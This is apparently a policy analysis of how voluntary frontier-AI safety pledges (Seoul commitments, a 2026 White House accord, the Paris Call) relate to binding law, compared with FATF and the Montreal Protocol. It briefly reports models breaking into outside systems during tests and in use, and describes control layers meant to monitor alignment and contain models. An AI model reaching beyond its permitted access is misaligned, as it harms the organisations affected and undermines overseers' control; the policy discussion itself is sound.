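The best evidence that the commitments had an effect is in SB 53. In the law's opening findings, the California legislature noted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice but that not all of them were reporting enough, and it gave this as a reason to make reporting compulsory. Three companies had published frameworks before the Seoul summit and twelve had done so by late 2025, most of them around the summit's deadline. Some of the other nine would probably have published one anyway, but it is unlikely that all nine would have done so at that time.

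The Seoul commitments seem to have spread a practice that a few companies had begun, making it easier to put into law. This explanation fits the American laws and the EU code but not Article 55, and there is too little evidence to say whether it fits South Korea.

### Preparing the way for law or delaying it

Supporters of voluntary commitments argue that they let companies try out a rule before it becomes law. Lawmakers can then see what is practical, and companies have less reason to fight a law that requires what they already do. California is their best example. SB 1047, which went well beyond what companies had promised, failed, but a year later the state passed SB 53, which stayed close to their existing practice.

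Critics reply that a voluntary promise gives a government an excuse to wait. In May 2024, Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, and officials answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". The next government promised a law that July, but Britain still has none. Companies can also use a summit pledge to improve their reputations without changing much. Vilas Dhar, who heads an American foundation, warns in a foreword to the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) that pressure for real protection can fade once nearly every government can point to a commitment.

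Britain and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, but South Korea passed a frontier AI law within months and Britain has none, so a voluntary commitment clearly does not determine whether a country legislates. It may have more influence on what a law contains. CSIS suggests that the mild terms of California's SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" on bills in other states after it passed, and New York's amendments are consistent with that. The commitments probably helped legislators require what companies were already willing to do, but they did much less to bring into law the promise that might one day force a company to give up a product.

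Legislators would not necessarily have passed stricter laws without the commitments. SB 1047 failed mainly because much of the industry opposed it and the governor thought it targeted the wrong models. Without the Seoul text, America might just as easily have had no frontier AI law at all.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most governments that endorsed the Seoul ministers' statement have not passed a law with binding, economy-wide duties that reach AI model developers. Schwab and colleagues mapped 20 jurisdictions, 16 of which endorsed the statement. Of those 16, the EU and South Korea have such laws, and the EU's law also applies in France and Germany. The other 12 have no such duties: Australia, Britain, Canada, Chile, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates.

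Schwab and colleagues examined four topics: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least some text on three or more of them, but only 20 of the 101 laws, guidelines and strategies in the study are binding. Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation are in binding law. Outside the EU, no model developer has a binding duty to report a serious incident.

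The Seoul ministers had named help with chemical and biological weapons as a severe risk. Two years later, the study found 127 provisions that prohibited some use, ability or result of AI, but only one concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No provision set a level of ability at which a ban would take effect. Criminal laws against the weapons themselves may address some of this risk, and the study left out military and national security rules.

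Governments have been more willing to set up institutions. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. Many of these bodies were set up around the time of the summits, and their limited role is roughly what the summit texts asked for. The Seoul leaders praised the new safety institutes and promised to link them, but did not promise to give them any powers.

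Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would place binding duties on developers but have not yet passed them. Two Chilean experts told the researchers that they did not expect their country's bill to pass in its present form, because universities, companies and campaigners had opposed it and the government that took office in March 2026 did not support it.

A count of binding laws can understate what a government achieves. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies in Japan take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Another expert said that Canada's voluntary code carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it. The difference may depend on whether companies expect the government to make trouble for them later if they ignore its guidance, which is hard to tell from a guideline's text.

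The twelve also have a practical reason to hesitate, because the companies they would regulate are abroad. Adams and colleagues, who studied 135 countries up to September 2025, found that 126 had made some commitment to responsible AI. Of the policy areas those countries' frameworks covered, 58% had binding rules in richer countries but only 22% did in the Global South. Dhar attributes the difference more to weak bargaining power than to a lack of legal skill, since a government may not want to impose duties on a supplier it cannot replace.

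## The White House accord and the Paris Call

The United States has more bargaining power over frontier developers than any other country because most of them are American. In September 2026 its government used that power to get promises from them rather than pass a law. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI). Six weeks later France collected signatures for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which, like the accord, is not backed by any statute.

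### The accord's four layers of control

The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. The table combines the four layers of control described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) with the deadlines that the companies and the president's AI task force agreed on 3 December.

| Layer | What each company should have | Deadline |
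|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and measures to stop it from breaking into other systems | Minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checks | A team that tests whether the controls work and whether problems get fixed | 31 December 2026 |
| External audit | An independent auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | 31 December 2026 |
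| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors that receives reports from the other three | January 2027, for board reviews |

The third layer goes further than the laws of California and New York, whose legislators dropped a requirement for outside evaluation. But the accord's single page of terms leaves open what makes an auditor independent and who sees its findings. The companies must also hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may start work without an agreed standard.

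Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. The phrase would probably help a company in court, because judges do not usually enforce a promise as a contract if the parties did not mean it to be legally binding. The December deadlines don't change this, because a company that misses one faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

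The signatories disagree about what should come next. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The accord states that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering doing so.

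For now, the task force is responsible for the work. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it. The task force adopted a charter in mid-October. It can set dates and call meetings, but the accord gives it no power over a company that ignores them.

This was the administration's second voluntary scheme of the year. In June, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* contrasts this review with the mandatory reporting that President Biden had ordered.

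### What the Paris Call promises

President Macron presented the Paris Call on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies as signatories. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and no longer included the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The other nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia.

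The wording also differs. In the French and Dutch versions, the signatories call for urgent results in "verification" as well as in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Canadian version omits "verification". In a treaty, this difference could cause a dispute over what each party had accepted, but here it has no legal consequences.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to sign both the Paris Call and the White House accord.

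Developers commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The developer alone decides what is appropriate. A company that has never let an outsider test its models could argue that refusing is consistent with its existing practice. If legislators copied this clause into a statute, they would have to name an authority to decide what is appropriate, or the duty would be almost impossible to enforce.

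In another, much more exact clause, developers commit to having mechanisms that can shut down their models, "including during training and internal use", with no exception for cases where this seems inappropriate. The clause covers only operations within the developer's control, so it does not apply to copies of a model that other people have downloaded. A parliament could make this a legal duty fairly easily, since an inspector can ask a company to demonstrate a shutdown.

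The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so the commitment depends on such standards existing. Britain signed the call but has no binding standards for frontier models, and nothing in the call stopped its business secretary from rejecting a legal duty to test them.

One promise in the Paris Call could require new laws. Governments committed to give whistleblowers confidential channels for reporting systemic risks without fear of retaliation. A government can set up these channels itself, but it normally needs a statute to stop private employers from dismissing people who use them. The call sets no deadlines and no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth.

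### The "joint guardrails" of the United States and China

The United States and China, the two largest absentees from the Paris Call, have held their own talks on AI. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that AI needed some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent added that the leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

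Spoken promises can bind states. In 1933 an international court held Norway to an oral assurance that its foreign minister had given Denmark about Greenland. But until the two governments publish a text that says what the "joint guardrails" are, which companies they cover and what counts as violating one, Congress can't draft a law to implement them, and outsiders can't tell whether either country has broken its promise.

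### The blocked Senate bill

Five days before the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, planned to ask the Senate to pass a bill requiring safety testing before new AI models are released, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner says AI safety can't wait*. He sought unanimous consent, which allows the Senate to pass a bill without a vote if no senator objects, but a Republican objected. Belmore (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, that Warner would keep trying.

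One objection is little evidence of how many senators oppose a bill, but it forces supporters to use the ordinary procedure, which takes weeks of floor time and usually 60 votes to end debate. Warner's request was therefore more a way to make his opponents object in public than a realistic attempt to pass a law.

A broader bill had better prospects for a while. In mid-September, negotiators from both parties were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). That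 report appeared hours before the White House signing, so the accord itself did not cause the stall, though some senators may have known it was coming.

Bills lapse if Congress has not passed them before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Warner and the negotiators would then have to reintroduce theirs.

### Federal pre-emption of state laws

The same Senate draft would have overridden, or pre-empted, state AI laws. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject. Pre-emption matters because state laws are the only American statutes that make developers keep any of their Seoul promises.

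Congress has not pre-empted those laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to draft federal legislation overriding conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The White House (2026) proposed a national policy framework to Congress, which has not enacted it. California's law therefore remains in force, and New York's is due to take effect in January.

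Pre-emption would not necessarily weaken the rules. In June OpenAI proposed a "reverse federalism" that would copy recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A federal version of California's statute would apply the same rules to developers nationwide. The danger for anyone who wants enforceable duties is a federal statute that removes the state laws and puts little in their place. The voluntary accord would then be the main American constraint on frontier developers.

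### Enforcing a pledge through existing law

Suppose that in January 2027 a developer announces that an independent auditor is checking its safety controls, when no auditor has started work. Nobody could sue the developer for breaking the accord, but older laws could apply to the false announcement.

The first is consumer protection. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The Commission would have to show that the announcement was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that it mattered to their decisions, as it would for a hospital that chose the model because of the audit. A first violation usually leads to an order against further deception, and the company pays a fine only if it breaks the order.

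Google had certified that it followed Safe Harbor, a voluntary set of privacy principles negotiated by the United States and the EU. In 2011 it settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had misrepresented its compliance when it launched a social network called Buzz. In 2012 it paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had broken the order from that settlement by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser. No American statute required companies to follow Safe Harbor, but a company that claimed to follow it could face charges if it didn't.

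This route works much less well against a company that misses a deadline and keeps quiet. A broken promise is deceptive only if the company never meant to keep it or let customers believe it had been kept. The Commission's chairman helps lead the task force, so he should know which companies have met their deadlines, but he may be reluctant to act against the president's partners in the accord. State attorneys general have similar powers and do not answer to the president.

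Investors can sue as well. If a company's prospectus misstates an important fact, people who buy the shares generally don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Basu reports that a leaked Anthropic prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning would protect the company against a claim that it had hidden the danger, but not if the prospectus also described safety controls that did not exist. A warning can also mislead. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for describing security problems as a possibility when it allegedly already knew of one. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. Courts tend to dismiss claims over vague statements such as "we take safety seriously", so a company takes less legal risk if it promises less.

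Government contracts offer a more direct method:

1. An agency writes the promise into a contract, for example by requiring an outside audit of any model it buys.
2. The developer signs, and the promise becomes a contractual duty.
3. If the developer breaks it, the agency can end the contract or claim damages.
4. If the developer knowingly hides an important breach while billing the government, it may owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. An employee who brings the case can receive a share.

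In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's claim that the company had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity rules in federal contracts. But an AI developer can avoid such contract terms by not selling to the government.

Licences are harder to avoid. If the Commerce Department requires an export licence for advanced chips or for access to a model, it can make an audit a condition of the licence. A company that breaks the condition violates export law, which carries heavy fines and, for wilful violations, prison. The condition has to serve national security or foreign policy, and the condition would not stop a developer from releasing an unaudited model only to Americans.

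California law offers a simpler way to make the accord's promises enforceable. If a developer copies them into its published safety framework, the state can fine it for breaking them. The six companies could do this now, but the risk of fines gives them a reason not to.

### The lawsuit of 12 November

A lawsuit in San Francisco will test how far general business law can restrict AI development. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. As of early December, there was no public sign of a ruling.

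California's unfair competition law covers "unlawful", "unfair" and "fraudulent" practices, and a judge can order a company to stop them. The law has been used before in a case about voluntary pledges. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), an activist accused Nike of making false statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, which were covered by Nike's code of conduct. The state's Supreme Court held that the statements could count as commercial speech, which has weaker constitutional protection, and let the case continue. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million.

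The new plaintiffs face obstacles that Kasky did not. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property, although the court decided in 2023 that an advocacy group can qualify by spending its own resources to counter the practice. A chief executive's warning that AI could be catastrophic supports the plaintiffs' argument that building it is unfair, but it also undermines any claim that the company deceived the public. A judge may well decide that halting an industry is a matter for the legislature, especially in a state that has just passed a frontier AI law that doesn't forbid building the models.

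The case is an imperfect test of whether a court will enforce a pledge, because the plaintiffs want far more than the companies promised in the accord or the Paris Call. A narrower suit, over a specific false claim about audits, would be more likely to succeed but would achieve much less.

### The arguments over voluntary rules

Vice President JD Vance defended the accord by saying the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The best evidence for this approach is its speed. If the companies meet their first deadline, they will have hired outside auditors within 93 days of signing. Congress took 17 months to pass the implementing act for the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty the Senate had already approved.

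Voluntary rules are also easier to change. The task force added dates to the accord after two months without a vote. By contrast, five years after the latest changes to the chemical weapons schedules, more than half of the treaty's members had not reported bringing them into national law. But companies can loosen a voluntary rule as easily as they tighten it, and several have already weakened their pledges to pause.

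One argument against binding rules is that they would slow American developers while their Chinese competitors carried on. Warner rejects this argument in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). It has some force against limits on training, because an American law could not easily restrict training in China. It is weaker against a law like Warner's, because a duty to test models before releasing them in the United States could also apply to Chinese developers. The accord, by contrast, covers only the six American companies that signed it.

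Critics can point to incidents that preceded the accord. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models reached outside systems during tests. All three had already published safety frameworks, so written rules and internal controls were not enough. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had disregarded internal safety concerns months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. This is a strong argument for the accord's outside auditors and for giving them legal powers, because executives who ignore their own staff could also ignore auditors who lack such powers. It doesn't prove that a statute would have prevented the incidents.

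Starting with a voluntary accord makes sense because it is fast, but speed doesn't justify stopping there. Congress could write the same four layers into law. Companies that intended to keep their word would bear little extra cost, but they would no longer be free to stop complying. If one of the six companies has no auditor on 1 January, the task force could do little more than name it, which would show the accord's weakness most clearly.

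## Money laundering and ozone rules that most states enacted

Publicly naming a state or company that ignores a voluntary rule achieves more if others act on that information. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989, issues recommendations against money laundering that are not legally binding. It also publishes a list of states that fall short, which may make foreign banks wary of doing business in them. Most states have written the recommendations into law. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has done at least as well by combining binding limits with trade restrictions and a fund that pays for compliance.

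### How FATF checks a state's laws

The 40 recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) include that states should criminalise money laundering and terrorist financing, require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and set up an office to analyse the reports. FATF has only about 40 members, but nine regional bodies apply the same standards to their own members. According to FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*, 205 states and territories have committed to the recommendations. Since the recommendations are not a treaty, no parliament has to ratify them, and governments can go straight to drafting a law.

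Experts from other countries evaluate each state roughly once a decade:

1. They compare the state's laws with each recommendation and choose one of four ratings, from non-compliant to compliant. FinIntegrity explains that the second-best rating, "largely compliant", allows only minor shortcomings.
2. They visit the country and rate its effectiveness in 11 areas, such as supervising banks and prosecuting launderers. A "moderate" rating still means that the state needs major improvements, according to a guide by the Isle of Man Gambling Supervision Commission.
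3. The other members discuss the report before FATF or the regional body publishes it.
4. If the results are poor enough, the state usually gets about a year to improve before FATF decides whether to list it.

FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* explains that the state has to prove its system works. This requirement is much stricter than the OPCW's method for chemical weapons laws, which starts from what governments say about themselves.

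States score far higher on the first set of ratings than on the second. FATF (2022) summarised the results for the 120 states and territories with a completed evaluation.

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Satisfactory laws across the 40 recommendations | 76% |
| Adequate laws on who really owns companies and trusts | 52% |
| Effective in practice at making that ownership transparent | 9% |
| Effective supervision of banks and other firms | 10% |
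| Effective prevention by those firms | 3% |

The share of states with satisfactory laws was 36% in 2012 and doubled in about ten years. The comparison is rough because FATF revised its recommendations in 2012. According to Nershi (2024), 96% of states are compliant or largely compliant with the most basic duty, making money laundering a crime.

It is much less clear that these laws stop money laundering. Nershi describes leaks showing that banks and law firms routinely broke the rules, and field experiments in which banks failed to screen customers properly. Rich countries were among the worst. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite estimates that authorities intercept between 0.1% and 1.1% of illicit funds. They add that these figures leave out the crimes the laws deter, which nobody can count.

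In late 2025, FATF began a round of evaluations that gives more weight to effectiveness. The round will take nearly six years, so it is too early to say whether practice has improved.

### The grey list

FATF keeps two public lists. The "black list" contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as restricting financial transactions, but only to apply extra checks to Myanmar. The "grey list", which does not restrict transactions, contains states that have promised to fix serious weaknesses by agreed dates.

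A grey listing can still pressure a parliament, because governments tell banks about it. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reproduces a notice in which the US Treasury tells American financial institutions to consider FATF's position when they review their procedures. A bank in New York might then examine payments from a listed country more closely, or close the account a local bank there uses for dollar payments. The local bank and its customers would face delays and higher costs, giving them a reason to press their government to pass the laws FATF wants.

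FATF's present listing system dates from 2010. FATF's early members preferred peer pressure, and *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) describes how they could not agree even on a list of states with good laws. FATF first listed non-members in 2000. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund strongly criticised the process, and FATF had removed every name by 2006.

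Between February 2010 and June 2016, FATF listed 57 states and removed 46 of them, almost always after they had significantly changed their policies. On 30 October 2026 it removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, and warned Vietnam about its slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026). Some states are listed again after being removed. Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq, which FATF had listed in the 2010s, returned to the list in June 2026, according to the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026).

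### Morse's evidence on legislation

The political scientist Julia Morse tested whether listing speeds up legislation in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). She followed states from 2010 to 2015 and recorded when each one criminalized terrorist financing to FATF's standard. In the largest version of her analysis, 74 of 137 states did so.

Morse used a survival model, which doctors use to compare how long patients live under different treatments. Here the model analyzes the time until a state passes the law, and estimates how much faster listed states do so than unlisted ones that also lack it. In the main checks in the study's appendix, listed states passed the law at about six to ten times the rate of unlisted ones. If 1% of unlisted states without the law passed it in a given month, a ratio of eight would mean that about 8% of comparable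 listed states did.

The ratio was generally higher for states more integrated into world markets, which fits Morse's explanation that banks and investors enforce the rules. This pattern did not hold when the analysis distinguished between levels of the list.

The ratio is probably not the effect of publicity alone, because FATF does not choose states at random and a listed state also gets an action plan, deadlines and regular reviews. The plan may require the same law that Morse measured. Morse controlled for a state's eligibility for listing, abundance of credit, administrative capacity and alliance with the United States, among other things. She also matched 12 listed states with 12 unlisted ones. But the listed states' lead in administrative capacity was larger in the matched groups than in the full groups, and more capable governments might have legislated sooner anyway. The ratio is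 so large that listing very likely had some effect, though the study can't separate the fear of how banks would react from the help and pressure that come with an action plan.

### Whether banks respond

Morse also found that listing was associated with a fall of about 14% in cross-border bank liabilities, which are mostly deposits and debt. When Case-Ruchala and Nance repeated this analysis, they noticed that missing data had reduced the listed countries in the model from 47 to 10. The effect disappeared when they included all 47. They had to drop Morse's control variables to include them, but dropping the controls made little difference in the smaller sample. They also found no effect on portfolio investment.

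The newest evidence supports Morse. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) combines several types of financial data and looks for a sudden change when FATF published its decisions. It estimates that grey-listing reduces banking and capital inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. The effect on outflows was smaller and less certain. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies.

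Their design is better suited to detecting a short-term reaction, and an earlier study they cite found that the number of payments to listed countries fell by 7% to 10%. Banks therefore probably do respond, but not everywhere or in every kind of transaction. The threat of listing may work even where banks don't respond, because a finance minister who expects investors to leave has a reason to legislate.

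### What the laws cost

FATF complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach, passing laws without paying attention to results. This is predictable, because a state can leave FATF's list by carrying out an action plan. It is also easier for a parliament to require companies to name their owners than for officials to check thousands of names.

The economic damage falls mainly on people who had no part in writing the laws. An exporter in a poor country often needs a letter of credit, in which the buyer's bank guarantees payment, and may not get one if foreign banks have cut ties with local ones. Morse's 2019 draft, *International Financial Regulation and Disruptions to International Trade*, links FATF listing to a 41% fall in exports in one passage and a 53% fall in another. Both figures look too high to be the effect of listing alone, especially as she found the decline only in countries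 where contracts were risky. The damage can outlast the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows recovered by only 40% to 70% after FATF took a country off the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships.

Governments can also use the recommendations as an excuse to control their critics. In December 2020, Turkey's parliament passed a law whose title referred to the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The law also let the interior minister suspend staff of civil society groups whom prosecutors had charged with terrorism offences, charges they had often used against journalists and human rights activists. FATF had criticised Turkey's rules in a 2019 evaluation but had not asked for this power, and it put Turkey on the grey list in 2021 despite the new law. In 2023 FATF revised its recommendation on non-profit groups to call for proportionate measures that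 do not disrupt legitimate work.

The grey list is also easier to use against small states than against powerful ones. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for the transparency of company ownership, but never put it on the list. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, and FATF raised the rating in 2024. A year later the US Treasury exempted all American companies from the requirement.

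### Ozone limits that tighten without ratification

The Montreal Protocol entered into force in 1989 and has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. They have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls.

The Montreal Protocol originally required industrialised countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 and 1992 the parties tightened this to an almost complete end to production and use by 1996. They did not need new ratifications, because Article 2 of the protocol lets them tighten the limits on any chemical it already covers. Such a change, called an adjustment, binds every party six months after the UN notifies them of it. The parties can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and industrialised countries,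 though they have so far always agreed by consensus.

An adjustment binds states but does not change their domestic laws. The chemical weapons treaty has a similar rule for its schedules, and most of its members have been slow to bring the latest change into force at home. Congress addressed this problem for ozone in 1990, when it amended the Clean Air Act to require the Environmental Protection Agency to issue rules holding companies to a faster schedule whenever the parties speed up the protocol's.

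This division of work may also help the rule survive in court. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court refused to enforce the parties' decisions on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide. It held that the decisions were not federal law, partly because letting an international meeting make American law would raise constitutional problems. The case didn't concern adjustments, but an AI statute that let an international body set a compute threshold directly could face the same objection. A statute that required an American agency to update the threshold would be safer.

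Adding a new group of chemicals to the protocol takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, coolants that had replaced CFCs but are powerful greenhouse gases. More than 160 parties have ratified it. Congress passed the law needed to implement the amendment in December 2020, almost two years before the Senate consented to ratification, so the United States avoided the breach that had followed its ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

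### Trade limits, licences and a fund

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol gave countries a trade incentive to join. Parties had to ban CFC imports from non-parties in 1990 and CFC exports to them in 1993. Non-parties were exempt only if they showed that they met the treaty's limits. A country that made refrigerators but not CFCs therefore risked losing its CFC supply if it didn't join.

Developing countries had a different objection, that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay for the repair. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost of compliance. The fund could pay, for example, for the new equipment a factory in India needed to make refrigerators without CFCs. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The parties gave the fund a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

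The fund also helps pay for government ozone offices in more than 140 developing countries. These offices do much of the work that National Authorities do under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they have regular outside funding. An office that still has staff and records after an election is less likely to lose a draft law.

In the 1990s smugglers began selling newly made CFCs as recycled ones, which were still legal. The parties to the Montreal Protocol responded with a 1997 amendment requiring each state to license imports and exports of the controlled chemicals. By the mid-2010s, nearly all of the protocol's 197 parties at the time had reported a licensing system. Only about two-thirds of the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have all the minimum laws in place. The ozone requirement was somewhat easier to meet, because a ministry can often set up import licences by regulation,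 while the convention requires new crimes, which normally need an act of parliament.

The Multilateral Fund gave governments another reason to act. In 2011 its executive committee decided that a government must confirm it had an enforceable system of licences and quotas before the committee would approve further money for phasing out HCFCs, another group of coolants. The chemical and biological weapons treaties do not link money to legislation as directly.

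Good laws did not prevent every violation. In 2018 American government scientists and their colleagues reported that air samples from monitoring stations showed emissions of CFC-11 rising since about 2012, although production should have ended worldwide by 2010. Countries' own reports had not revealed the violation. Other researchers traced about half of the increase to eastern China. China had already banned the chemical, and emissions fell after it stepped up enforcement.

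### What reviews of treaties have found

Two successful regimes can't show how treaties usually work. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed the wider evidence and concluded, as their title states, that *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records, found 224 quantitative studies of treaty effects, and combined the results of the 82 better-quality ones.

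Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their drafters intended, while those on human rights, the environment, security, humanitarian matters and the sea mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators can choose that seemed likely to make these other treaties more effective. In a brief for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman say more cautiously that such mechanisms "could" help.

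The caution is justified because treaties with penalties differ from those without them in many other ways, and states may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply. The review also measured final effects such as better health or less pollution, so a treaty can produce laws in every country and still fail by that standard. FATF's low scores for effectiveness suggest that its recommendations might fail in this way, but the recommendations are not a treaty, so their record is only indirectly relevant to the review's findings.

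The Montreal Protocol has enforcement mechanisms that most environmental treaties lack, so its success need not contradict the finding about those treaties. It is also unclear how much of the early progress was due to the treaty. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in 1997 that many countries had cut CFCs by more than it required in the late 1980s, before most of its limits applied. They concluded that countries were largely acting in their own interest. Their finding does not explain the later, complete phase-out in developing countries, where the fund and the trade limits had more influence.

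### Capacity or incentive

The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that most states obey most of their treaties most of the time. When states fail, the cause is usually an ambiguous text, a lack of money and expertise, or the time it takes to change an economy. Penalties are expensive to impose and rarely help with these problems. They recommend clarifying the rules, making states' conduct visible and helping states that are struggling.

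The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is high because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. They called a treaty "deep" if it makes states act very differently from how they otherwise would. States have more to gain by cheating on a deep treaty, so it needs stronger penalties.

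To see why, suppose a rule would cost a country's industry $100 million, and a government that ignored it had a one in four chance of being caught. If the government cared only about money, a penalty would have to exceed $400 million to change its mind. Training officials would not change that figure, but better monitoring would lower it.

FATF's record partly supports both sides. Listed states legislated much faster, which is consistent with the incentive argument. But help may matter more once the law exists. More than 80% of FATF's own members, mostly large economies, scored well on understanding and responding to their risks, compared with 19% of other states in the network. However, rich countries with plenty of officials also neglect to enforce these laws.

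Iceland, Trinidad and Tobago and Papua New Guinea all still lack complete chemical weapons laws, but they moved faster when FATF listed them:

- FATF put Iceland on the grey list in October 2019, and it carried out the required reforms and left the list a year later.
- Trinidad and Tobago was on FATF's list from 2010 to 2012.
- FATF listed Papua New Guinea in 2014, its parliament passed a set of laws against money laundering in 2015, and it left the list in 2016.

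These are only three examples, and finance affects more of a country's economy than nerve agents do, but they suggest that a shortage of lawyers is rarely the only reason a country fails to pass such laws. Even Papua New Guinea, a fairly poor country, found people to write several bills when not doing so looked expensive.

The two views are harder to separate in the ozone regime, which used help and penalties together. In 1995 Russia told the other parties that it could not end its use of CFCs on time after the collapse of the Soviet economy. The parties restricted its exports of the chemicals, and foreign donors later paid to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000. Russia did lack capacity, but the restrictions also gave it less reason to keep producing. Similarly, money from the Multilateral Fund helps countries comply, and the risk of losing it gives them a reason to do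 so.

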